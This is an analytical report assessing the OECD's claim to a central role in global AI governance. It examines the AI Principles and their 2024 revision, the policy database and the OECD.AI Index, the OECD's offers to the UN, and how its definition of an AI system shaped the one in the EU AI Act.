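# The OECD's case for a central role in international AI governance

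## What the OECD is and what role it claims

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It dates from 1961 and has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. It collects comparable statistics, analyses policy and draws up common standards on subjects from taxation to schooling. Its work on artificial intelligence began with a forum in 2016, and in May 2019 its members adopted a Recommendation on AI, which the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation contains the AI Principles: five for trustworthy AI and five addressed to governments. Since then it has added the OECD.AI Policy Observatory (a public website of AI policies and data, running since 2020), a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports, and a questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they manage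 risk.

The OECD bases its claim to a central role in international AI governance on this work. It believes other bodies, above all the United Nations, should build on its definitions, data and monitoring instead of starting again. Anyone judging that claim has to separate three questions that OECD statements tend to conflate: whether governments adopted a text, whether anyone then used it, and whether it changed what anyone did.

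### Members, secretariat and legal tools

The OECD's member governments make its decisions in the Council, which normally acts by consensus. They also send national officials to committees and working parties on particular subjects. AI falls under the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which dates from March 2022. Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, has led the secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff in Paris, since 2021. The secretariat does the research, drafts the texts and runs the Observatory, but it cannot commit a government to anything.

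The Council's two main instruments are Decisions, which are legally binding on members, and Recommendations, which are not. Members chose a Recommendation for AI. A government that signs up to a Recommendation (an Adherent) makes a political commitment to do its best to follow the text, but no court or fine enforces that commitment. The only pressure to comply comes from periodic reports and comparison with other Adherents. Non-member countries and the European Union may also adhere.

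The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in June 2020 as a separate initiative of governments and experts, with its secretariat at the OECD. GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. The merged partnership includes all OECD members, the European Union and, at the start, six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. Its members meet "on equal footing", according to the co-chairs' summary of a ministerial meeting (GPAI, 2026), and the OECD secretariat supports them. But GPAI membership does not include a seat on the OECD Council, which adopted the Recommendation and can amend it. India and Brazil, for example, can help shape the programme of work but cannot vote on the Recommendation that underlies it.

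OECD documents on AI therefore differ in authority. AIGO and its secretariat together prepared the submission that went to the UN in March 2024, and the working party considered it at two meetings, on 29 February and 26 March. National officials therefore saw the text, though "considered" does not mean that they approved it. The secretariat's AI division sent the submission of April 2026, with no mention of the working party. Speeches are the secretariat's account of itself. The OECD attaches a disclaimer to blog posts and other pages on the Observatory, stating that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the views of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries. It attaches the same disclaimer even to the co-chairs' summary from GPAI (2026).

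### The offer of March 2024

The OECD gave its fullest account of what it thinks it can do for others to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for proposals on global governance. The advisory body's interim report had listed 15 functions that international governance of AI would have to perform, with a rough time for setting up each. In a table, the OECD (2024) matched each function with work it already did and, for nine of them, added a "possible action" with the UN.

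| Function on the UN list | Time the UN body allowed | Existing work the OECD named | Joint action it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment: a public review of AI policies at least every six months | 6–12 months | A policy database, with a survey of national contact points every six months and a yearly review | Extend the database to the UN members it lacks, possibly under joint branding |
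| Horizon scanning: a report on risks that cross borders | 6–12 months | An Expert Group on AI Futures, at work since 2023 | A UN representative in the group |
| Norm elaboration: negotiating binding and non-binding frameworks | 24–36 months | Guidelines for multinational companies, with pointers to the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention | Help in bringing the relevant stakeholders into the talks |
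| Enforcement: information sharing, dispute resolution, liability schemes | Over 36 months | A complaints procedure under the guidelines for multinationals; the AI incidents monitor | A second version of the monitor with the UN; perhaps certification of out-of-court services for small cross-border claims |
| Stabilisation and response: emergency capacity, off-switches | Over 36 months | The Expert Group on AI Futures | None |

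For scientific assessment, the OECD had a finished product that did nearly what the UN body described, including the six-month cycle. For emergency response, it had an expert group that was still exploring risks and remedies, which it had already listed under horizon scanning. It said that over time it could help formalise recommendations. Its offer on verification, the last function on the list, was little stronger. The UN body wanted schemes to ensure that AI systems comply with international law, but the OECD proposed a procedure for comparing industry initiatives with its own guidance on responsible business conduct.

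Enforcement is the row whose label least fits the activities listed under it. The OECD runs a dispute mechanism under its guidelines for multinational enterprises, in which national contact points in 50 countries take up complaints about companies, including complaints about technology. But the procedure is non-judicial, and the OECD wrote that the contact points would benefit from more capacity to understand AI cases. The incidents monitor's record of harms may help an enforcer decide where to look, but the monitor doesn't compel anyone to act.

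The OECD does offer less further down the list of functions, though the number of joint actions is a poor measure of this. The six functions without a joint action include access to benefits, where the OECD deferred to the UN, and international coordination, where it already shared a platform with seven other organisations. The OECD had working products for analysis, but could offer only discussion for anything that requires authority over a company or a state. The UN body itself, however, allowed more than three years for each of the last three functions, which suggests that no one had built much.

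This is consistent with how the OECD described itself in the same document. It said its primary function was to be "a forum for expert analysis and sharing of best practice", working with business, and it credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity building and in human rights law. It was making the fairly modest claim that others should build on its work. But under capacity building, the OECD also listed a toolkit and nine reports of its own and proposed to advise governments jointly with the UN, so the division between their roles is less clear in practice.

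### How officials put the claim in 2025 and 2026

Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's Director for Science, Technology and Innovation, gave the argument missing from the 2024 table in a March 2025 speech, *Jerry Sheehan’s speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (Sheehan, 2025). He said the OECD wants national AI rules to be compatible, so that a system built in one country can operate lawfully in another. He ruled out full harmonisation as an aim because countries differ in history, economic priorities and use of AI, so their rules will differ too. Sheehan argued that compatibility requires technical standards based on a common understanding of basic terms, such as what counts as AI and what counts as an AI incident. Without that common understanding, work on standards may increase the fragmentation it is meant to reduce.

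The reasoning is sound but limited. Two regulators can set different duties and still have compatible rules if they define their terms the same way, and someone has to supply the definitions. The reasoning leaves open whether regulators who borrow a term from the OECD actually end up with compatible rules. A speech can't settle that, because it depends on how regulators use the term and what effect it has.

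Cormann took a more practical line at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, in a speech the OECD (2026) had announced as covering how it "supports governments, people and businesses". In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), he describes four ways the OECD helps governments. It helps them understand how AI technology and its main players are developing, for instance by tracking investment and public computing capacity. It also helps them track and classify risks, and compare their policies with those of their peers, for which it had released an AI Index the day before. Finally, it helps them coordinate through GPAI. The first three provide information, while the fourth gives governments a place to meet. Writing in *G7 France* for the G7 summit in June, Cormann made a similar distinction about economic reform in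 general, saying that the G7 gives political direction and the OECD supports it with analysis.

The OECD was more insistent in its submission of 30 April 2026 to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the UN General Assembly had set up for all its member states. The short document urged the Dialogue three times to avoid duplicating existing work. It said a successful Dialogue would draw on and amplify "internationally agreed references". The references it listed were the OECD's own definition of an AI system, its scheme for classifying systems, its definition of an AI incident and the reporting framework built on that definition. For evidence it pointed to the Observatory. According to the submission, the Dialogue's value would lie in bringing existing deliberations to a wider audience.

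The 2026 text gives the UN a smaller part than the 2024 text did. In 2024 the OECD proposed a jointly branded database and a UN representative in one of its expert groups. In 2026 it mostly asked the UN to pass on what the OECD already had. Some of the difference arises because the 2024 text responded to a list of functions, while the 2026 text responded to a questionnaire with 300-word boxes. Some may also come from authorship, since a staff division can promote its own products more freely than a working party of national officials can. The phrase "internationally agreed" also doesn't specify who agreed.

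### Who is outside

Limited membership is the main objection to the OECD's claim, and the problem extends beyond the OECD. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, compared seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were parties to none. According to a footnote, the count excludes UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so it does not show that the 118 countries had no part in any international text on AI.

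GPAI had 44 member countries after the merger, and Malta and Saudi Arabia brought it to 46 in February 2026. The European Union is not one of the 46, since the 38 OECD members and six original partners already made 44 and the April submission lists the EU separately. The other 147 of the UN's 193 member states are outside GPAI, and the gap is wider for the OECD alone. The OECD points out that the 46 countries span six continents, but Senegal is the only one in Africa.

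In reply, the OECD can point to its merger with GPAI, which Sheehan presented as a gain in inclusivity with room to expand further. The two new members support that claim a little. The organisation has also held workshops with stakeholders from Africa, Asia, Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean to prepare an AI Policy Toolkit for governments. In its April submission, it added that inclusion is only a start, since countries need knowledge and capacity before they can take part meaningfully.

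That last point is fair, and it applies to UN forums as much as to the OECD. But the workshops address a different complaint from the critics'. The toolkit is meant to help governments assess and improve how well they align with the AI Principles. Outside participants can influence how a country applies the Principles but have no say in their content. GPAI also doesn't intend to admit everybody. Its co-chairs wrote of expanding "on the basis of shared values". It is hard to tell how strictly the members apply that test, since the Principles refer to democratic values and Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has just passed it.

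China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, but it does sign broader texts. It was among 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States and the EU, that endorsed the declaration of the February summit in India, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional seat in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Chinese institutions produced 35 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025, about a third, according to figures used by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

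This absence matters more for some of the OECD's functions than for others. Countries can adopt a definition they did not help write, but emergency response and mutual reassurance require the other party to take part.

Some analysts doubt that any organisation should have a central role. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and describes the current spread of institutions as the best fit for a fast-moving technology. On that view, the OECD's incomplete membership is less of a defect, since no single body has to include everyone. But the OECD then becomes one useful body among several, and its case against duplication is somewhat weaker, because some overlap keeps such a network adaptable.

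### The UN's own plans

The UN has begun to produce its own evidence on AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published a first assessment on 1 July 2026. The OECD (2026) then published a guide to four OECD resources that it says the panel's report "recognises": the AI Index, the incidents monitor, the Policy Observatory and GPAI.

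The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports this unevenly. In one sentence, it names the incidents monitor and a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as examples of independent incident records. It cites the Index and a UNESCO method for the general point that a country's AI capacity has several dimensions. The reference list has no separate entry for the Observatory. GPAI appears under a wrong name, "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", in a list of venues each of which the panel judged "thematic, partial and ad hoc", so the mention is weak evidence of recognition.

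The guide also omits more substantial citations. The panel relied on an OECD competition paper for its account of market concentration in the AI supply chain, and on an OECD assessment of 23 countries for the finding that most governance frameworks ignore research on persuasion. Its description of AI systems, which infer from inputs how to generate outputs, is also close to the OECD definition but doesn't credit it. These examples show that experts working for the UN know OECD research and find it usable. But this is limited use by report writers, and it isn't evidence that any government acted differently.

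On institutions, however, the panel leaned towards the UN. It repeated the figure of 118 excluded countries and called a UN-based platform a promising place for continuous dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists, complementing existing venues. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. A standing panel that assesses AI for every UN member comes close to performing the function for which the OECD had the most to offer in 2024.

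The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first; most others ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion of the meeting held later that month under rules of anonymity. Several participants saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear. The General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

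The Geneva meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance did not displace the OECD from the work it does best, because a forum with one meeting left cannot maintain definitions or databases. The OECD's policy database lists the Dialogue among the initiatives it tracks. A national contact point added the entry, the OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), on 13 May, and an OECD analyst updated it four days later. The governments' ranking is less favourable to the OECD. They most want help with capacity, which the OECD named in 2024 as the UN's strength.

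Tanner and colleagues report that UN Secretary-General Guterres, opening the Geneva session on 6 July, went beyond dialogue and called for a global governance system to shape AI for the good of humanity. Negotiators of such a system would need agreed terms and some record of incidents, and the OECD already has both. In 2024, however, it had little to offer for enforcing such a system's rules or verifying compliance. Most of the states that would have to accept the OECD's terms had no vote when it wrote them.

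## The AI Principles and the database that tracks them

The AI Principles are the oldest of the references the OECD wants other bodies to build on. They fill about three pages of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). As evidence that they matter, the OECD cites the governments that have signed them and a public database of more than a thousand AI policies. Since February 2026 it has also scored its member countries on how well they carry out part of the text.

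### Five principles and five recommendations

The principles are mainly for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate AI systems. In plain words, they are:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by extending what people can do, reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, and should build in safeguards such as human oversight.
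3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it affects should be able to understand its output and challenge it.
4. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, even when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way.
5. AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep them traceable and manage their risks continuously.

The five recommendations are for governments. They should invest in AI research, encourage private investment, and foster the data, computing power and networks that AI needs. They should make it easier for trustworthy systems to move from the laboratory into use, for instance by letting developers test them under controlled conditions. They should train people and support workers whom AI displaces. Finally, they should cooperate across borders, including on technical standards and comparable statistics. Most of this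 second half is about developing AI and spreading its benefits rather than restricting it.

### Drafting, adoption and the G20

In May 2018, the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to scope the principles. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society joined it, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee drafted the principles from the group's results and approved the draft in March. Ministers adopted the principles at the OECD Council on 22 May 2019.

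Forty-two countries signed the Principles at the start: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In the OECD's announcement, reprinted as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), then Secretary-General Angel Gurría predicted that the Principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". To support this prediction, the OECD pointed out that its Privacy Guidelines, which also aren't binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

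The OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines are a fair precedent for the AI Principles, since they show that general, voluntary principles can end up in law. But it is hard to tell how far the guidelines shaped national laws and how far national laws shaped them. Sweden had passed a national data protection law in 1973, so the guidelines partly reflected what some countries were already doing.

The Principles spread beyond the first signatories within weeks. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies "welcomed" a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. Elsewhere, the OECD writes that the leaders "endorsed" them, which is slightly stronger. The G20 includes China, and the Osaka text is the closest China has come to accepting the OECD's Principles. But the text did not make China an Adherent, so it created no expectation that China would implement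 the Recommendation.

The number of Adherents has grown slowly from 42 in 2019. The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* gives 46 governments as of July 2021. By March 2026 Saudi Arabia had signed, as one of 10 Adherents from outside the OECD, according to Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. With the 38 OECD members, that makes 48. The OECD gives the figure as "over 50 countries" on its website, without explaining it. It may be counting G20 governments that accepted the Osaka version but never signed the original.

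### The revision of May 2024

The Council revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, after a five-year review. It kept the five principles and five recommendations but changed the wording under them and three of the headings. The table compares the current text with the OECD version in force until then.

| Subject and clause | Until May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (1.4) | Systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk | The same for security risks; people should also be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
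| Misinformation (1.2 and 1.4) | No mention | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies; mechanisms should strengthen the integrity of information where technically feasible; both subject to freedom of expression |
| Misuse (1.2) | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Safeguards such as human agency and oversight, including against misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
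| Environment (1.1) | Protection of natural environments as one example of a benefit | The same, with "environmental sustainability" as an explicit aim |
| Business conduct (1.5, formerly 1.4) | Systematic risk management at each phase of a system's life | The same, plus responsible business conduct, including cooperation with suppliers and users; labour and intellectual property rights join the listed risks |
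| Interoperability (2.3) | Mentioned elsewhere, for datasets and technical standards only | Governments should cooperate within and across jurisdictions so that their rules on AI work together |

The fifth principle, on accountability, grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, but the Council moved most of the extra text, on traceability and risk management, from the fourth principle. The addition on shutting systems down is a more substantial change because the earlier text had no equivalent.

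The OECD describes the changes to the transparency principle as clarifying what information AI actors should provide. The changes also affect who should get that information and when. The old wording said that people harmed by a system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The new wording says that everyone affected should get such information, including the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". The clause on challenges no longer specifies what the information should contain. The Council also replaced "outcome" with "output", which is arguably narrower. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, the output may be a credit score, while the outcome is that the applicant doesn't get the loan.

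The smaller changes to the recommendations mostly add items to lists. The Council added open science and open-source tools to the things governments should consider funding, and social protection to the forms of support for displaced workers. It barely changed the recommendation on international cooperation, replacing "metrics" with "indicators".

The revision supports one part of the OECD's case, that it can maintain a shared text for other bodies to rely on. Such a text needs updating, and in about five years the OECD's members noticed that generative AI had exposed gaps in the Principles, agreed on new wording and adopted it by consensus.

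### The policy database

The OECD calls its Policy Observatory the "primary vector" through which governments put the Principles into practice. The site has country dashboards, live data on AI investment and research, and a catalogue of tools for making AI systems trustworthy. It also has a database of national AI policies, which is the important part for assessing influence.

Governments supply much of it themselves. Since 2019 the OECD has run an online survey in which national contact points, the officials whom each government names for the purpose, review and update their country's entries and submit others. OECD analysts add entries as well. Early on, the database held over 800 initiatives from 69 contributors, one of which was the European Union. According to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, governments had reported over 1,000 by May 2023, from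 more than 70 jurisdictions. In March 2025 the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021) still put the total at over 1,000, now from 69 countries and territories and the EU. The OECD then replaced the database with a redesigned version, the Policy Navigator, and the OECD's *Introducing GAIIN* announced over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. (GAIIN stands for Global AI Initiatives Navigator, another name for the same tool.)

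Some of that growth reflects new policies and some reflects better collection. The reported total barely changed for almost two years, then rose by about 300 with the redesign, which the OECD credits with greatly increasing coverage. The count also includes entries that aren't national policies, such as one for the navigator itself, which a contact point added in July 2025 (OECD, 2025).

The database is a valuable reference work. An official drafting an AI strategy can see in an afternoon what dozens of other governments have tried, and it would be wasteful for the UN to gather the same material again. But the OECD goes further, saying that the 1,000 initiatives of May 2023 "follow the OECD AI Principles". In a stocktake from the same period, it treats the reported initiatives as ones that countries launched to implement the principles.

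A policy's inclusion in the OECD's database doesn't show that the AI Principles influenced it. The survey gathers national AI policies in general, and the guidance for contact points invites "pre-existing or new" ones, so a policy can qualify even if it is older than the Principles. Canada, for example, launched a national AI strategy in 2017. The database also has far more contributors than the Principles have Adherents, so many entries come from governments that never signed. Some of those governments may have borrowed from the Principles, but an entry in the database can't show whether they did.

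Even where a policy closely resembles the Principles, it may have other origins. The European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and many of the same governments later adopted UNESCO's recommendation. A national strategy that calls for transparency and accountability could have drawn on any of these three documents, or it could reflect what officials already wanted.

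Governments also have a reason to report more policies. Riyadh Daily wrote that Saudi Arabia ranked third in the world in the OECD's Observatory, after the United States and the United Kingdom, but did not explain what the ranking measured. If a government can advertise its place in the Observatory, it benefits from having more entries there, whether or not the policies work.

The OECD's other main evidence is the review that preceded the 2024 revision. In it, the Digital Policy Committee concluded that the Recommendation is "a significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking and that Adherents are implementing it. But the committee also proposed the Recommendation and looks after it, and its members are the governments under review. Although those governments know best whether they used the text, they have little reason to report that they signed it and then ignored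 it.

An independent study could provide better evidence of whether the Principles shaped national laws. Researchers might compare successive drafts of a law with the Principles, ask the officials who wrote it which sources they used, or compare Adherents with similar countries that did not sign, before and after 2019. In its background note to the Recommendation, the OECD cites no such study and relies on its own review. For now, the evidence for the Principles' influence comes from the organisation and governments that wrote them.

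### The OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026, the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, a more systematic attempt to measure implementation. It covers the OECD's member countries and combines 28 indicators, some already on the Observatory and others new. The secretariat prepared it with a group of outside experts and discussed drafts with national officials.

The Index is a composite that reduces many different measurements to a few comparable scores. According to the OECD's technical paper (2026), the secretariat first makes the data from different countries comparable and fills gaps with estimates. It then converts the indicators to a common scale, since one can't add dollars of investment to numbers of graduates. Finally, it weights the indicators and combines them. The weights matter a good deal, because a country with strong research and weak retraining programmes moves up if research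 gets more weight, even if nothing in the country has changed. Other indices of national AI readiness often rate the same country differently for reasons like this.

The paper reports results for 2023 and 2024 and tests how sensitive they are to choices of method. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, *ОЕСР* (2026), the results differ markedly from country to country, and the OECD plans to extend the Index to all members of GPAI.

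The Index is a limited measure of the Principles' influence because the OECD built it around the five recommendations to governments, not the five principles themselves. A country could in theory get an excellent score while its companies and agencies ran opaque and unaccountable AI systems.

The OECD also describes the Index as measuring both national AI capabilities and progress in implementing the Recommendation, which are easy to confuse. A rich country with good universities, fast networks and plenty of investors would do well on many measures of AI capability even if the OECD had never written about AI. The Index could still be useful to such a country, for instance by revealing that it lags on training, but that wouldn't show whether the Recommendation had made a difference.

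The Index's results don't allow the comparisons that might show whether the Recommendation has had an effect. They start in 2023, so there is no baseline from before the Recommendation was adopted in 2019. Every OECD member is an Adherent, so the Index also has no non-signatories for comparison. Later editions will show change over time, and a country that climbed after reforming its policies in line with the Recommendation would be worth a closer look.

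### Whether the text is too general

One explanation for the missing evidence is that the Principles are too general to constrain anybody. The wording partly supports this criticism. Almost every provision uses "should", and governments often need only "consider" a measure. In the principles and recommendations, the phrase "as appropriate" appeared four times before the 2024 revision and now appears seven times. The three additions qualify new commitments on shutting down dangerous systems, cooperating with suppliers and users, and making national rules interoperable. A company that builds no means of overriding its system can say that none was appropriate, and the Recommendation doesn't assign anyone to judge whether that is correct.

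The OECD presents this looseness as deliberate. It wanted a standard that was "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time" in a fast-moving field. The flexibility also allows for the differences between national rules that Sheehan pointed to. The United States, Japan and France could all sign in 2019, and Saudi Arabia could sign later, because the text required none of them to change its legal system.

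The reply explains well why governments signed, but it does less to explain why their signatures should matter, because a text that governments with such different practices can all accept requires little of each. The argument about durability is better, but it has limits. The ten provisions have survived the arrival of generative AI, though the Council had to rewrite the definition of an AI system after four years and much of the detail after five.

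General principles can still have some effect if someone regularly checks what governments have done about them. The 2024 revision is ambiguous on this point. The original Recommendation instructed the committee to monitor implementation and report to the Council within five years and "regularly thereafter". The new version drops the word "monitor" but sets a timetable, under which the committee must report by May 2029 and then need not report again for ten years.

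## The definition of an AI system and the EU AI Act

The OECD's Recommendation also defines an AI system. This definition's influence is easier to trace than that of the AI Principles, because the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, differs from the OECD's current one by only a few phrases. Those differences matter more in a law than in a Recommendation, because they can determine whether a company has legal duties. Apart from its separate rules for general-purpose models, the Act does not apply to software that falls outside the definition.

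### Three versions of the definition

The OECD adopted its first definition of an AI system in May 2019 and rewrote it in November 2023. Both versions and the EU AI Act's definition describe a "machine-based system", but the three differ on most other points.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 |
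| What the system does | "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" outputs | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three and "content", as examples | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 |
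| Adaptiveness after deployment | No mention | Systems vary in this too | A system "may exhibit" it |

The OECD (2024) explained its changes in a March 2024 memorandum, and its blog post *What is AI?* covers the main points. The 2019 text assumed that people define a system's objectives, which doesn't describe every system well. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, but the rule's purpose, avoiding accidents, appears nowhere in the code. A language model trained to imitate human writing picks up objectives from its training data, and its engineers may not know what those objectives are. The OECD adds that a system's development always traces back to a human, even when its objectives are implicit.

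The OECD replaced "makes" with "infers" in its definition of an AI system. Engineers usually use "inference" for the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, as when a spam filter labels an email. The OECD also applies the term to building the system, as when the filter derives a model from thousands of labelled emails.

The OECD added "content" to the outputs listed in its definition to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. In an analysis of the Act's drafts, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues argue that any definition that lists "content" as an output already covers generative AI.

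Adaptiveness means that a system keeps changing in use, as speech recognition does when it adjusts to one person's voice. Regulators have reason to care about this because a safety check done at launch may not hold for later versions.

In the OECD's 2023 text, autonomy and adaptiveness appear in a second sentence, only as ways in which AI systems vary. The Act includes both in the definition itself. Adaptiveness remains optional, but the European Commission treats some degree of autonomy as a necessary condition.

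### How the EU arrived at the wording

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 with a definition rather different from the OECD's. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) traces how it changed. Like the OECD's 2019 text, the Commission's definition included human-defined objectives and three of the same outputs. But it said "software" instead of "machine-based system", and it required developers to have used at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission also listed "content" as an output, well before ChatGPT appeared.

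The last group in the annex was controversial because almost any software uses some statistics or search. Technology companies complained that the definition covered too much, while some campaigners and researchers wanted a broader one, arguing that ordinary software can do the same harm.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Pingen (2023) reported in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Council narrowed the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council deleted the annex but moved several of the disputed statistical techniques into the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. It also introduced the word "infers".

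The European Parliament instead dropped the techniques from the definition. A draft circulating by March 2023, which Biometric Update printed next to the OECD's 2019 definition, was plainly a reworking of the OECD's text. It added that objectives could be "explicit or implicit" and replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones. Parliament adopted this version on 14 June, against the advice of its legal affairs committee, which had wanted a much narrower definition. The adopted text left out "content" and explained in a recital that content counts as a prediction.

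Parliament explained the change in the same recital, saying the definition should be "aligned with the work of international organisations working on artificial intelligence" for the sake of legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. Recital 12 of the final Act keeps this aim. It doesn't name the OECD, but no other organisation had a definition so close to the one Parliament chose.

The OECD Council adopted its revised definition on 8 November 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* both reported that the EU was expected to use the new definition. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December, and the agreed text included the new OECD wording.

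### Who influenced whom

The OECD has a good claim to have supplied the basic structure of the Act's definition. Its 2019 definition came two years before the Commission's proposal, and Parliament deliberately returned to it. Without the OECD definition, the Act might well have kept a list of techniques in its own, since both the Commission and the Council had proposed one. The Council's shorter list still remains in recital 12, which gives machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable a system to infer.

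Most of the OECD's 2023 additions appeared first in EU texts, which suggests that in these cases the EU influenced the OECD. The Commission's proposal included "content", and the Council's position included "infers". Parliament's draft included "explicit or implicit" and "physical" eight months before the OECD adopted them. Of the main changes, only adaptiveness has no earlier counterpart in the EU versions that Trincado Castán compares.

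The order of publication may not show which text influenced the other, however, because OECD delegates discussed drafts before the Council voted, and a phrase could have passed from those discussions into an EU text. The idea of inference is also older than the Council's position. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2019 OECD expert report in which AI systems turn what they perceive into models and interpret those models to formulate options. It traces the OECD's account to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

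The OECD's explanations for revising the definition support more than one reading. Its memorandum gives alignment with processes under way in the EU and Japan as one reason for revising it early, ahead of the rest of the Recommendation. This implies that the OECD was at least partly following the pending EU law. But an OECD post on the update says that it reinforces the organisation's "foundational position". Press reports at the time differed in the same way. Euractiv's headline said the OECD had updated its definition "to inform EU's AI Act", while DailyAI wrote that the OECD had fine-tuned it to align with the Act.

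Overlapping membership explains much of this. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members belong to the OECD and make up more than half of its membership, and the European Commission takes part in the OECD's work. In autumn 2023 these governments were negotiating the Act in Brussels while approving the OECD's definition in Paris. Settling on two different texts within a month would have been odd.

But the same governments didn't control the whole process. Two of the new phrases appeared in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, and the Parliament has no vote at the OECD. The United States, Japan and 14 other OECD members outside the EU also had to accept the revised definition, because the OECD Council decides by consensus. The OECD's most useful contribution in 2023 may have been to win wider agreement for words that the EU was about to put into law.

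Sun and colleagues describe the relationship as a "bidirectional feedback loop", and the dates support this. The OECD led in 2019, but by 2023 the EU supplied many of the words, and largely the same governments settled the wording in both places. The OECD can fairly say that it shaped the Act's definition, but it originated less of that definition than the match between the two current texts suggests.

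### The same words with a different scope

Two bodies can use the same words and still disagree about what those words cover. A simple chess program, for example, might look several moves ahead and score each resulting position with a formula written by its programmers. It then picks the move that leaves it best placed if the opponent also plays well. This method, called minimax, doesn't need to learn from data.

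Under the OECD's explanation, the program is an AI system. It runs on a machine and has an explicit objective, and the OECD lists game-playing systems as examples of systems with such objectives. It works out a move from the position on the board, and that move is a decision that changes a virtual environment. The OECD also discusses IBM's Deep Blue, a program of this kind that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It treats Deep Blue as symbolic AI, in which humans supply the knowledge, and attributes its good moves largely to its ability to reason about how the game might go.

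The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lead to the opposite answer. The Commission gives a minimax chess program as an example of "classical heuristics", which it places outside the definition because they apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. It starts from recital 12, under which the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. That exclusion goes back to the Council's 2022 position, and the OECD's definition has no equivalent.

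The Commission's position isn't easy to apply. Elsewhere in the guidelines it counts search methods among the techniques that make something AI, and minimax is a search method. It also counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and these draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied. The difference may be that an expert system reasons from its rules while simpler software only executes them, but a chess program that compares thousands of possible sequences of moves also seems to reason.

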